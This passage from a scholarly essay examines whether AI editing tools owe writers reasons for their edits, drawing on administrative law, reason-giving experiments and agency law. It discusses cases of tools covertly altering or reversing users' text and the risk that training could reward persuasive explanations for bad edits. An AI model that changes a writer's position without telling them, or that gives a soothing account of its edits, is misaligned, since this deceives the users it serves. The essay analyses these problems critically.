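Naming a law is often not enough to justify a decision, because many laws leave officials a wide choice. Mashaw notes that elections control this choice only weakly, since voters elect legislators who give broad powers to unelected officials. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he argues that officials' authority depends largely on their promise to use specialized knowledge, and that their explanations are the only evidence that they have used it. This goes too far, because predictions that usually come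 true are also evidence, but such a record does little to show that an agency used its knowledge in a particular case.

Mendes, in *The Foundations of the Duty to Give Reasons and a Normative Reconstruction*, applies this ground to the public as well. The European duty dates from the treaties of the 1950s, and it lets governments and citizens follow how institutions use the powers those treaties gave them. Mendes also warns against reducing the duty to whatever courts will enforce. Judges often defer to experts on technical questions, such as whether a bank is likely to fail, and in those cases the duty has to guide officials as they decide.

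### Subjects and objects

Mashaw thinks officials owe people reasons even when the instrumental grounds for giving them are weak. Suppose an official correctly stops someone's benefit, and the person has no hope of winning an appeal. A letter of reasons wouldn't correct an error or help the person challenge the decision, though it might reassure the public.

The argument begins with the philosopher John Gardner's account of responsibility, which holds that rational beings need reasons for what they do because their lives would otherwise make no sense to them. When officials use power over people without giving reasons, they ignore people's capacity to reason. People can then only obey, because they have been given nothing to understand, accept or dispute. In Mashaw's words, this treats a person "as a mere object of the law or political power". It uses people as a means to the state's purposes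 and denies them the respect due to citizens who can think for themselves.

This argument is incomplete, because my need for reasons for my own actions does not by itself show that you owe me reasons for yours. A stranger who declines to lend me a bicycle has not denied that I am rational. Mashaw fills the gap by arguing that the individual is democracy's basic unit of value, so a democracy's decisions can be legitimate to people who dislike them only if officials can explain how those decisions serve some recognizable common purpose. This makes the argument stronger for governments but harder to apply elsewhere. A company that edits text does not claim to act for its users collectively, so applying the argument to it would require another premise, perhaps about the company's power or about attributing to users words they did not write.

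Mashaw treats the right to reasons as fundamental, so people should not lose it just because the law denies them a hearing or an appeal. Not every breach has to go to court, however, since codes of conduct, ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints) and internal audits can also encourage institutions to give reasons. This concession is sensible, but it means that even the strongest argument for a right to reasons does not settle what should happen when an institution fails to give them.

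The legal rules can also depend on why reasons are required. Boughey (2021), in *The Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*, asks whether a judge may repair an official's poor explanation by adding better reasons from the background of the case. This might sometimes be acceptable if reasons are meant to satisfy a court that the decision was reasonable, but not if they are meant to show respect for the person affected, because the official still hasn't justified the decision to that person. Canada's Supreme Court divided on this question in *Vavilov*, a 2019 immigration case. The majority thought judges should not ordinarily supply the missing reasons.

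The same difference would arise with edited text. If a writer can look up the convention behind a moved comma, the instrumental grounds may not entitle them to any further explanation. But if reasons are owed out of respect, the explanation has to come from whoever made the change.

### Who is asking

People give different reasons to different audiences. Mashaw takes this point from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that people use reasons to establish, repair or deny relationships, and that the relationship determines which reasons are acceptable. "My supervisor told me to" may satisfy the head of an office but probably won't satisfy a parliamentary committee or a court.

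Mashaw sorts officials' relationships by who has power over whom. Officials give reasons "bottom-up" to superiors, legislatures and courts, which can penalize an official who fails to explain. They give reasons "side-to-side" to officials of similar rank, who may refuse to cooperate without them, and "top-down" to members of the public, who usually depend on the official and have much less bargaining power. An official therefore has the weakest incentive to explain a decision to the people it affects most, which may be why the law has to require reasons.

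Top-down reasons can also benefit those at the top. A legislature can't watch every office, but if officials must explain their decisions to applicants, disappointed applicants will notice suspicious explanations and complain. A company could use explanations to its customers in the same way. For example, a sharp rise in complaints that a tool was "adjusting tone" in legal letters might alert the company's managers to a fault their own tests had missed.

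GitHub's explanation of the advertisements in developers' pull requests fits this pattern fairly well. Thousands of affected developers, many of them paying customers, could embarrass the company or move their code elsewhere, so GitHub had a practical reason to explain quickly. A single user whose post Instagram misdescribed on Google has far less leverage.

Gardner's account of responsibility is a reason to be cautious about tailoring explanations in this way. An official who tells a supervisor that a refusal saved money, and tells the applicant that it followed from the evidence, may be giving each of them part of the true explanation. But if only the money mattered, the applicant has been given a reason that nobody acted on. Courts have rules about false reasons and reasons that officials think of after the decision. Tilly's theory explains why people give such reasons so readily.

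### A reason applies to more than one case

In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who gives a reason therefore takes a position on other cases too. *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* (Kochan, 2026) draws on Schauer's article for the idea that the law demands reasons partly to make decision makers commit themselves.

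Suppose a city official refuses to let a café put tables on the sidewalk because the sidewalk is less than two meters wide. That reason applies to every sidewalk in the city that narrow, whereas a plain "no" would settle only the one application. If a café on an equally narrow sidewalk applies next, the official must either refuse again or point to a difference. The official might say that the second street has no cars, so people can walk around the tables. That new reason would also apply to other streets without cars.

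Suppose the second café belongs to the mayor's cousin and gets its tables with no explanation. Because the official cited the two-meter rule in refusing the first owner, that owner can ask whether the official applied it to the second café. If the official had just said no, the owner might suspect favoritism but would have no stated standard to hold the official to.

The wording of the reason determines how much the official has committed to. "The tables would get in people's way" covers more streets, but gives the official wide discretion to treat two similar cafés differently. "Because it is your café" is no more general than the refusal itself, so it hardly counts as a reason. The commitment Schauer describes is a presumption in favor of treating like cases alike, so the official can still change course if a stronger consideration turns up later.

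An official who commits to a reason has to choose a rule before seeing all the cases it will cover. The two-meter limit might rule out tables on a quiet dead-end street where nobody would object. An official who foresees this may prefer to give no reason, or one too vague to commit to anything. *Goldberg* partly avoids this problem because it lets a recipient get an explanation without requiring the official to write a precedent. The Court did not require a comprehensive opinion at that early stage, partly because such opinions mainly help reviewing courts and guide future decisions.

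Commitment is especially difficult for language models. Suppose an editing tool tells a patient advocate that it changed "causes" to "may cause" because the cited study found only a correlation. It should then make the same change when the drug's manufacturer writes in a press release, on equally thin evidence, that the drug "causes" remission. But a model that writes a new explanation for each user normally has no access to the explanations it gave other people. Its explanation can sound like a policy that nobody has adopted. To make the commitment real, the deployer would have to write the rule into the tool's instructions and test whether the tool's edits follow the rule.

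### Acceptance and legitimacy

Reasons may also make people more willing to go along with decisions. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about the law and their dealings with the police and courts. People who thought the procedure had been fair were more willing to accept the outcome, even when it went against them. Kochan, citing Schauer, claims that people are also often more likely to comply the more confidence they have in the reasons an authority gives.

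Tyler's finding shows that people care about more than winning, but it is only indirect evidence for a duty to explain. The people Tyler interviewed judged fairness by things like whether they could have their say and whether officials were polite and even-handed. Someone can be treated in all these ways without receiving a written reason. Survey answers also don't show how far fair treatment produces acceptance, or how far existing trust in the authorities leads people to see their treatment as fair.

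Even if giving reasons reliably increased acceptance, that would not show that it made power legitimate. Psychologists often use "legitimacy" to mean the belief that an authority deserves obedience. The sense that matters for a duty to give reasons is whether power is rightful, and people can be mistaken about that. They may accept an unlawful decision because the letter was courteous, or resent a lawful one that the official explained well.

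The British writers who preferred the AI's paragraphs, despite disliking the idea of seeming more extreme, show that people can accept an edit without approving of its effect. A fluent note explaining each edit might have made them even happier with the text. That would suit a company that wants fewer complaints, but it should trouble anyone worried about writers' control over their own opinions, because a soothing explanation could make people less likely to check the edit.

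### Decisions without reasons

The law allows many decisions to be made without explanation. Kochan notes that in the United States, legislatures, courts, most juries and, for the most part, the president have no legal duty to give reasons, but agencies do. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons, or none at all. For example, a trial judge may rule on a lawyer's objection by saying only "sustained".

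A jury doesn't explain its verdict, even though the verdict can send someone to prison. This is probably partly because jurors have to agree on a verdict but not on the reasons for it. Three jurors may believe the eyewitness while the other nine distrust her but find the fingerprints convincing. A joint statement of reasons would force them to argue about matters they don't need to settle, or to sign an account that few of them believe. Privacy also lets jurors speak frankly, and an appeal court can find less fault with a verdict that comes without reasons.

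When a jury gives no reasons, the defendant is at a disadvantage because any mistake the jury made about the law goes unrecorded. The trial provides other protections. Both sides test the evidence in open court, the judge explains the law, and the jurors have no personal interest in the result. An AI edit usually has no equivalent public stage. If nobody can see how a decision was made, an explanation afterwards matters more than it would after a trial.

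General rules are another exception. In the US Supreme Court's *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), a Denver landowner objected that state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40% without giving owners a hearing. The Court ruled against the landowner. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule affects a large number of people, it is impractical to give them all a direct voice, and that their protection is their "power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He contrasted this with an earlier Denver case, in which owners had a right to a hearing because a board had charged a small number of them, each on individual grounds, for paving a street.

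*Bi-Metallic* is about hearings, but in American constitutional law the right to reasons usually comes with the right to a hearing. The case sets only a minimum. A later statute requires federal agencies to publish a concise statement of the basis and purpose of their binding rules, and courts have expanded this to require thorough explanations. The European treaties require reasons even for legislation. According to Craig, a law's preamble may be enough, but the courts may expect more detail when a decision singles somebody out.

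Under this distinction, a deployer's setting that makes an editing tool remove insults from everyone's text resembles a general rule, which the deployer could explain once on a public page. Applying the setting to one sentence is more like an individual decision, especially if the tool had to judge whether "liar" was an insult or a factual accusation. But users of a writing tool lack the alternative protection Holmes identified for Denver's property owners, who could vote. Users can complain or leave, but they don't elect whoever writes the tool's instructions.

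English judges have repeatedly refused to create a general duty to give reasons under the common law, the body of law that courts develop case by case. Bell (2019), in *Reason-Giving in Administrative Law*, examined 119 legal challenges about reasons from 2014 to 2018 to see what this meant in practice. Most were about whether the reasons were good enough, and outright failures to give reasons were rare. Specific statutes often required reasons, and published policies also helped ensure that officials gave at least an outline of their thinking.

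Bell offers several explanations for the judges' reluctance. A general duty might add little to existing duties, and it is hard to specify in general what every public body should explain. The argument that a general duty would encourage better habits also has weaknesses, and judges care less than academics about having one rule across administrative law. English law therefore offers little support for a single duty covering every AI edit, though it doesn't suggest that institutions can do without reasons. Its approach suggests building the duty up from particular settings, such as letters to officials or medical claims, where someone can say what an adequate reason would contain.

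### Cost, candor and finality

The obvious objection to a broad duty to give reasons is expense. In 1972, the US Supreme Court held that David Roth, a college teacher on a one-year contract, had no constitutional right to a hearing or to reasons when the college did not rehire him. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered this objection in his dissent, writing that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." Mashaw largely agrees, because a short statement costs far less than a hearing. American courts usually weigh the burden against the person's interest and the risk of error, using a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

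Marshall's reply is persuasive when a college has decided not to keep one teacher, since somebody there presumably knows why. It is less persuasive when officials make thousands of small decisions quickly, or when nobody has worked out a reason in words. Marshall also leaves out the burden of arguing over reasons once they exist, which accounted for most of the disputes in Bell's sample. Mashaw acknowledges a related danger, that courts' demands for fuller explanations can seriously impede regulation in the United States.

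When decisions affect many people in similar ways, the European Ombudsman's code of good administrative behavior lets officials save work by giving a standard explanation first and a detailed one to anybody who asks. An editing tool could do something similar, with one general note about punctuation and a fuller answer on request. This would work badly if the tool reversed a writer's conclusion, because writers who haven't noticed the change won't ask about it.

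A duty to explain is less likely to produce candor, because it can encourage people to write for the reviewer and give safe reasons that are unlikely to reveal what they were thinking. Jurors avoid this problem because they deliberate in secret and don't have to give reasons. That may be acceptable for twelve citizens who meet once and then go home. It is much less acceptable for a company whose system makes similar decisions every day, because the company's silence would also hide any pattern in them.

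The need for finality is a stronger argument against giving reasons in court than in AI editing. A legal system needs most disputes to end, and every stated reason gives the loser grounds to reopen the case. A writer can still reject an AI's changes to a draft, so explaining them at that point only delays sending it.

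## Whether having to give reasons improves decisions

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether officials make better decisions when they must give reasons. Schauer and many other legal scholars think this duty pushes officials to look beyond their own interests. The legal realists, American critics who became influential about a century ago, thought judges usually reach a result first and find the reasons afterwards. If so, requiring officials to give reasons doesn't change their decisions, only how they explain them.

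Until recently neither side had much evidence. In a draft of *Empty Reasons?*, the Cornell law professor Edward Stiglitz (2021) points out that courts and agencies explain nearly all their important decisions, which leaves few unexplained ones for comparison. To address this, Stiglitz used laboratory games and an unusual change in US procurement law.

### Reasons with and without a reviewer

The games, which Stiglitz describes in a post on *The Reasoning State*, put a participant in roughly the position of an official applying a statute. The participant received some money and instructions for sharing it. The correct split depended on information only the participant had, so the participant could easily profit by cheating. Stiglitz varied whether participants had to give reasons for their choice and whether a third party would review it.

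Suppose a participant in a hypothetical version of the experiment has ten dollars and is told to hand over eight if a hidden card is red and two if it is black. A participant who sees a red card can quietly hand over two. If the participant has to write a reason, keeping the extra six dollars means lying about the card or making up an excuse. That may be uncomfortable, but it is fairly safe if nobody will read the note.

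Participants who had to give reasons followed the instructions more closely, particularly when they expected a review. The abstract of Stiglitz's *Bureaucratic Reasoning* concludes that a duty to give reasons strongly deters abuse, but "principally if reason-giving is subjected to reasonableness review", meaning that someone checks whether the reasons make sense. Writing a reason may prompt some reflection by itself, but most of the benefit seems to come from expecting a reader who can object.

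Evidence from officials supports the same conclusion. In *Credible Reasoning, Contestation, and Dynamic Preference Production*, Bernstein describes research with Cristina Rodriguez based on interviews with staff from across the US federal government. The staff said they constantly explained their views to colleagues, political appointees, interest groups and courts, and considered the risk of a lawsuit in every important decision. Officials have a motive to present their work as thoughtful, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it comes from people whose decisions have real consequences.

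The games tested only the decision at hand. In *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, Stack points out that they did not test whether giving a reason constrains what the same person does next, the kind of commitment Schauer described. Stiglitz accepts that this needs testing and does not claim that reasons always constrain people.

### Contracts above $20 million

US agencies must normally invite competing bids for a contract or publish a justification for not doing so. They used not to have to justify awards made without competition under the 8(a) program, which supports small businesses owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people. Congress ended this exemption for contracts over $20 million, effective March 16, 2011. An official who wanted to award one of these contracts without competition then had to explain in writing why this was in the agency's interest and why the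 price was fair. Another official had to approve the justification, and the agency had to publish it. The rules on when officials could skip competition did not change, nor did the rules for smaller contracts.

Stiglitz compared the change in competition for large contracts with the change for smaller ones over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the smaller contracts to estimate what would have happened to the large ones without the new duty. In the draft, which covers new contracts from 2007 to 2015, the duty raised the chance of an agency holding a competition by about 35 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between years and agencies. The simplest comparison gave 25 points. The plausible range around the 35-point estimate is wide, roughly 15 to 55 points, but even 15 points would be a substantial effect for a change in paperwork.

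The draft also compared contracts just above $20 million with those just below it and found a gap of about 50 points. That comparison works only if officials and firms can't choose which side of the line a contract falls on. If an official trims a hard-to-justify award to $19.9 million, there is one more uncompetitive award below the line and one fewer above it, so the gap widens even though nobody has held an extra competition.

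The draft found no significant sign of this after the reform, but the published version of *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2025) reports "sorting around the threshold by sophisticated entities", so the 50-point figure is probably too high. The 35-point estimate seems more reliable, because leaving out contracts within $1 million of the threshold barely changed it.

Stiglitz treats the sorting as further evidence that the duty mattered, which is reasonable, since people rarely bother to avoid a duty that doesn't burden them. But the sorting also shows how people can avoid having to give reasons. A rule that made editing tools explain only changes above a certain number of words would have the same weakness, since a tool could reverse a conclusion by changing one word and not have to explain it.

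It is less clear that officials were thinking harder. Some may have started to write a justification, found they didn't have a good one, and opened the contract to bids. Others may have decided that a competition was less trouble than writing several pages and getting them approved. In the second case, the extra work would have deterred uncompetitive awards, and the content of the reasons would hardly have mattered. The study can't separate these explanations, or isolate the effect of giving reasons from the effects of approval and publication.

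The reform also had drawbacks. In the 2021 draft, the number of large contracts fell by roughly half relative to the number of small ones. The share of large contracts going to firms owned by Native American tribes and similar groups fell by about 35 percentage points, while the share going to firms with addresses in the Washington area rose by 21 points.

Stiglitz suggests that Washington firms may have had better access to lawyers who could handle the new procedure. Tribal firms may also have held more of the contracts that officials couldn't justify. Either way, more competition doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because Congress also created the program to help disadvantaged businesses.

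### Biases that reasons leave alone

Bias is harder to correct than selfishness because people tend to believe the biased reasons they give, whereas people who keep money they should share usually know what they are doing. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) tested two possible remedies for bias on a nationally representative sample of Americans. One was asking people for reasons. The other was cost-benefit analysis, which means listing a policy's expected costs and benefits, in numbers where possible.

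Giving reasons did almost nothing to reduce partisanship, the tendency to favor a policy because one's own party proposed it. Cost-benefit analysis significantly reduced support for such policies, and the benefit seemed to come from attempting the analysis, whether or not people did it correctly. Chen and Libgober suggest that cost-benefit analysis works better against biases that distort how people evaluate evidence. This seems plausible, because people asked for reasons can leave out any that count against their side, but people asked for costs have to list at least one.

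Giving reasons significantly reduced scope insensitivity, the tendency to ignore how large a benefit or cost is, but cost-benefit analysis did not. Cost-benefit analysis did reduce framing bias, in which people take more risks when a choice is about avoiding losses than when it is about making gains, but it did relatively little unless people also gave reasons. For both biases, the difference between the two procedures was too uncertain to show which worked better.

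The participants were ordinary citizens who used simplified procedures and did not face the scrutiny that regulators do. The political scientist Jack Blumenau also found, in a survey experiment on six issues in British politics, that giving reasons before stating an opinion had very limited effects on how consistent, stable or polarized people's attitudes were.

These results suggest that explanations may not correct a political lean in AI edits. A model that softens arguments for the death penalty may also write reasons that make the softening look sensible. A more specific requirement might work better, such as making the tool list every claim that its edit weakens or removes. The list would resemble the costs column in a cost-benefit analysis, and the writer could check it against the original.

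### The same editor, with and without reasons

Park and Lee (2023), in *Why "why"?*, studied people who edit other people's prose, unlike the research on officials and survey participants. They put 40 participants into pairs. One member of each pair wrote two short essays, and the other suggested changes to both and explained each change. The researchers then deleted the explanations from one of the essays, chosen at random. For example, they cut the comment "Rephrasing the ideas so as to connect them to the thesis statement" down to its first three words.

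The writers believed that two different people had edited their essays, but the same person had edited both. Differences in skill or manner between editors therefore couldn't explain which editor a writer liked better.

In the survey, the 20 writers did not rate the two editors significantly differently on expertise, how comfortable it was to receive their feedback, or how much of their input the writers used. The only significant difference was that writers thought the editor without explanations had used comments less than they wanted, which is unsurprising because the researchers had deleted part of the comments. With only 20 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the other measures.

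The interviews were much more favorable. Before learning what the study was about, seven of 11 writers said they preferred working with the editor who gave reasons. Two preferred the other editor, one of them because that editor's writing style was similar to their own, and two had no clear preference. After the researchers revealed the study's purpose, all 11 said that reasons help people write together. This is weaker evidence than the earlier preference, because by then the writers knew what the researchers were interested in.

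Several writers inferred from the explanations that the editor was more mature, more dedicated or more expert. This inference is sensible with a human colleague, because explaining dozens of edits takes effort and some knowledge of the subject. A language model can produce the same explanations without comparable effort, so a writer who draws the same conclusion about a model may trust it too much.

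Park and Lee did not test whether explaining an edit makes it better. Every editor had to write reasons for both essays, so any benefit to the editor's own thinking would have applied to both. Eight of the 11 writers thought the essay with explanations had turned out better, but the writers most often attributed an essay's quality to liking the topic or finding it easier. The editors thought that giving reasons helped their partners more than it helped them, and found it somewhat cumbersome.

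### Reasons without content

People sometimes respond to a reason even when it tells them nothing. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a library copying machine. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine, 93% agreed. When the person gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed.

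The result is less reliable than its fame suggests. Each of those percentages comes from only 15 or 16 people, so about five more people agreed when given the empty reason than when given none. When the request was for 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% when the real reason was given. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people distinguished between reasons even for small requests, and were more willing to give way when the reason was outside the requester's control, such as feeling ill.

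Langer's experiment therefore suggests that people are least likely to examine a reason when agreeing takes little effort, not that any sentence with "because" in it will persuade them. An edit from a writing tool usually feels like a small thing to accept, even when it changes an important claim. Users could easily accept "Changed for clarity" without examining it, as people in the experiment accepted "because I have to make copies".

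Stiglitz also studied how other people judged the decisions from the laboratory games. *Reasoning Dividends* (Stiglitz, 2022) reports that observers' trust depended on both the decision itself and the procedure around it, so the explanation was not all that mattered to them. But according to Stack, reasons improved people's opinion of a decision most when the decision looked dubious. Stack finds the results reassuring for people who think reasons are essential to legitimacy. The finding about dubious decisions could also be a warning, because those are the decisions people most need to stay suspicious of.

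### Whether a model can expect a review

The evidence that giving reasons improves decisions comes mainly from people who knew, before they chose, that somebody might object. Stiglitz's participants expected a reviewer, and the procurement officials knew that another official would read their justification and that the public could read it too. The reactions of the writers in Park and Lee's study and the people at the copying machine did not depend on such an expectation. A model could probably produce similar reactions by attaching a fluent reason to every edit, even if the edits were no better.

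A model has no salary or career at stake, and in most editing tools it doesn't learn during use whether the last writer rejected its explanation. Extra paperwork may have discouraged officials from skipping a competition, but it would not discourage a model from making a bad edit. If the tool generates the edit before the reason, the reason also comes too late to improve that edit.

Developers could imitate some of the effects of review. They could have the model write its reason first, so that the reason is part of the text it uses to generate the edit. They could also tell it that a human editor will check the result. During training, they could have reviewers score each edit together with the model's reason for it, and use the scores to adjust the model. The model might then edit more carefully because of past reviews, which is similar to expecting a future one. But the reviewers would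 need to see the original text too. If they scored only the reasons, training could teach the model to write convincing reasons for the same bad edits.

None of the experiments described here used a language model as the decision maker, so they can't show how well requiring reasons would work for one. Researchers could test this fairly easily by having a model edit the same drafts with and without having to write an explanation for review, and counting how many of the drafts' positions it reversed in each case.

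The people who configure a tool can anticipate a review as people ordinarily do. If Antell was right that instructions fixed the conclusion of the merger letters, the person who wrote those instructions might have hesitated if they had known they would have to defend them to an outsider. The senders are unlikely to provide this scrutiny, because the British writers rarely edited the AI's paragraphs. Under the procurement rule, an official had to approve the justification before the agency could award the contract, so the rule didn't depend on a busy member of the public spotting a bad one.

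## Whether an editing tool holds power over the writer

Officials have to give reasons largely because they hold power over people. Applied to editing tools, that argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever exercises power over a person owes that person reasons for how they use it.
2. A company whose tool changes a writer's words exercises power over the writer.
3. The company therefore owes the writer reasons for the changes.

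The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But premise 1 is too broad as it stands, and premise 2 is true of only some tools.

### Which kinds of power call for reasons

The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. This covers much of ordinary life. If Ben loves Anna and she doesn't love him, she has power over him, but whom she loves is her own business. Lazar accepts this, and also thinks the demands on power are looser when little is at stake and strictest when the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, which means settling, applying and enforcing the norms of an institution.

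Lazar argues that people can authorize this kind of power only if they can find out how its holders use it. Suppose a town lets a computer choose 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't tell whether the stranger is a constable, so it is hard to see why the order should have any authority, even if the computer did choose that person. On this view, explanations help to create authority.

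Lazar thinks the powerful owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. The powerful must be able to explain how their systems decide, but need not explain every decision. So even if an editing company governed its users, this argument would mostly require it to open its rules to public scrutiny. It would not require the company to give Antell a note about the last line of the merger letter.

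In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that individuals have a right to explanations. One example is a computer model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to score its teachers. After some of them lost their jobs, a math teacher named Sarah Bax asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. Vredenburgh argues that people need to be able to influence the rules they live under, adjust their behavior to those rules, and challenge mistakes, none of which they can do without knowing the rules.

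The explanation can be fairly general. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that assumed people earned their yearly income in equal amounts every two weeks. As a result, people with seasonal jobs received false debt notices. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own cases.

Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, whether public or private, and says it doesn't apply when the stakes are low. An employer might meet these conditions. Suppose a company's tool softens every firm claim in staff reports, and managers judge staff partly on how decisive their reports sound. An employee who knew the rule could object to it, word claims to avoid triggering it, or get a wrongly softened sentence restored. The user of a free app, unlike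 the employee, can switch to another one.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people usually have no right to an explanation even of a specific bureaucratic decision. One can reject that conclusion and still doubt that power alone creates a duty to explain. Even Mashaw's objection that unexplained power treats people as objects is about coercion. A more defensible version of premise 1 is that people owe reasons for using power when it has serious consequences and others can't reasonably avoid it.

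### The tool as an assistant

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that the writer controls the editing tool. The writer chooses to use it, can ignore its output, and decides what to send. A thesaurus also suggests words, and nobody thinks its publisher has power over the people who use it.

Research on writing tools gives this objection some support. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends that tools make suggestions only on request, because unsolicited help shifts control from the writer to the system. In its evaluation, writers who had to ask for each suggestion felt less ownership of the text than when they wrote alone, but they still felt some. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) found that people who seemed poor at checking individual suggestions could still steer the text as a whole. A writer might miss a changed verb and still decide what the piece argues.

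But a writer's sense of control is weak evidence that the tool isn't influencing them. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an AI assistant that had a built-in opinion. They were confident that they remained in charge, but the content of their writing still shifted. One participant who disagreed with the AI accepted a few of its suggestions while thinking about how to delete them. The researchers suggest that the sense of control may have hidden the AI's real influence, which was over the ideas that came up.

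This influence fits Lazar's definition of power, since the assistant can change the writer's ideas but the writer can't change the opinion built into the assistant. But the power is mild, and most writers can escape it by closing the assistant. Under the narrower version of premise 1, it would not normally create a duty to give reasons, although a writer would benefit from knowing that the assistant had an opinion.

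### When the writer can't refuse

The assistant objection relies on facts about the product, and for some products those facts are different.

Zach Manson's coworker asked Copilot to fix a typo, and Copilot also added an advertisement. Until someone noticed the line, Manson could not reject it, and GitHub controlled part of what appeared under his name. Telling Manson about the line would have ended most of that control, so he needed to know about the edit more urgently than he needed reasons for it.

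When a platform changes text after submission, the writer no longer has the final say, though in some countries authors' moral rights let them object to certain changes to their work. Sam Chapman had already decided how to describe Bloomhunter when Instagram generated a different description for Google's users. Writing a search headline is probably not governing in Lazar's sense. A platform that automatically rewrote rude comments would come closer, because it would be enforcing a norm about how people may speak.

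Some tools might also have a setting that the writer can't turn off. Suppose a city housing office accepts complaints only through a web form that condenses each one to a few words. A tenant writes that mold has made a child ill, and the form changes this to "concerns about damp". The tenant can see the change but must either submit the complaint that way or not complain. The legitimacy argument works here because the stakes are high and the tenant can't avoid the tool.

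The office might reply that the tenant ticked a box agreeing to the form's terms. Lazar is skeptical of this kind of defense, because consent carries moral weight only if people have a reasonable alternative. Consent also can't justify harm to people who never agreed, such as a neighbor whose ceiling leaks because of the same fault. This objection is much weaker against a Rewrite button, since the writer can leave the text alone.

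In a workplace, the employer may hold the power even if another company makes the tool. An insurer, for example, might require its clerks to send letters through a program that deletes apologies. An employer is usually entitled to decide what its letters say, so a clerk has little claim against the house style itself. The claim is stronger if the letters carry the clerk's name and a manager marks the clerk down for sounding cold. British government guidance, which Vredenburgh cites, already tells employers to set clear standards of conduct and record their reasons for disciplinary action.

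Neighbors for Strong Communities had very little control over Antell in the case of the merger letter. Antell went to the website voluntarily, saw the whole draft, and could delete it and write to Bonta directly. Someone in Antell's position still has an obvious complaint: the site offered to help with a letter while serving people who wanted the letter to make the opposite request. That complaint is about disloyalty rather than power, and a different body of law deals with it.

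### Duties that come from service

Agency law covers people who act for others, as lawyers do for clients. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American law, calls the person who acts the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal". Both must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must be loyal, follow lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal has given them.

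Agents must also keep their principals informed. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes section 8.11 of the Restatement, which requires "reasonable effort to provide the principal with facts" that the principal would want or that bear on the agent's duties. This duty doesn't depend on the agent having authority over the principal. A seller can dismiss a real estate agent at any time, but an agent who learns that the buyer has lost their financing must still tell the seller.

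An agent doesn't need explicit permission for every step. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the Postal Service would have charged $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant could reasonably believe the boss would approve, so the assistant probably had the authority to choose it.

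A writer who asks for proofreading authorizes comma corrections without mentioning each one. The request does not obviously cover changing "causes" to "may cause", because the writer may have chosen "causes" deliberately. Kolt notes that agents sometimes have to ask the principal to clarify an instruction, and an editing tool could ask the writer whether the request covers this change.

Agency law also explains why good writing would not excuse a tool that reversed a letter's position. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike some other fiduciaries (people with a legal duty of loyalty), who decide what would be best for the person they serve. An agent has to interpret instructions as the principal would currently wish. A tool that writes a superb argument for a position the writer rejects is therefore not acting as an extension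 of the writer.

The rules on divided loyalty are especially relevant to advocacy software such as Legisletter's, which serves both the organization behind a campaign and the members who sign the letters. Under the Restatement, an agent with two principals must tell each one about the other, along with any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgment. A principal's consent to disloyal conduct counts only after this disclosure, and only for a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect. Telling members at the top of the form that every letter will ask Bonta to drop the lawsuit would probably meet this standard, at least for the letter's conclusion, but a notice in the terms of service that AI may "adjust" a message would not.

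Neighbors for Strong Communities could reply that it never agreed to act for Antell, and that it was running its own campaign and inviting the public to join. That would be a good reply if the site had offered a fixed petition. It is less convincing for a site that promises to use "what you shared" in a personalized message and then writes in the first person.

### Whether agency law applies

Editing software is not an agent in the legal sense, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* warns that treating software as one could help companies avoid responsibility. After an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

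The company behind a tool may not be an agent either. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, which DeMott discusses, customers who had bid for hotel rooms argued that Priceline was their travel agent and had wrongly kept the difference between their bids and the rates it paid. They lost because they had no right to control how Priceline found the rooms. DeMott also points out in *Disloyal Agents* (2007) that garage mechanics and architects use their own judgment on behalf of customers without being agents under the common-law definition. An agent in the strict sense can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract, which an editing tool normally can't do.

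The service account is therefore best understood as a moral argument modeled on agency law. It rests on one party offering to do something for another, who relies on the offer and can't watch every step. A mechanic who is asked to check the brakes but replaces the engine should tell the customer, whether or not the mechanic is legally an agent.

Kolt adds that it is hard to say what an AI system "knows" and could therefore disclose. Placing the duty on companies partly avoids this problem, because they can disclose their instructions and test results even if nobody knows why the model chose a particular word.

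### What copyeditors do

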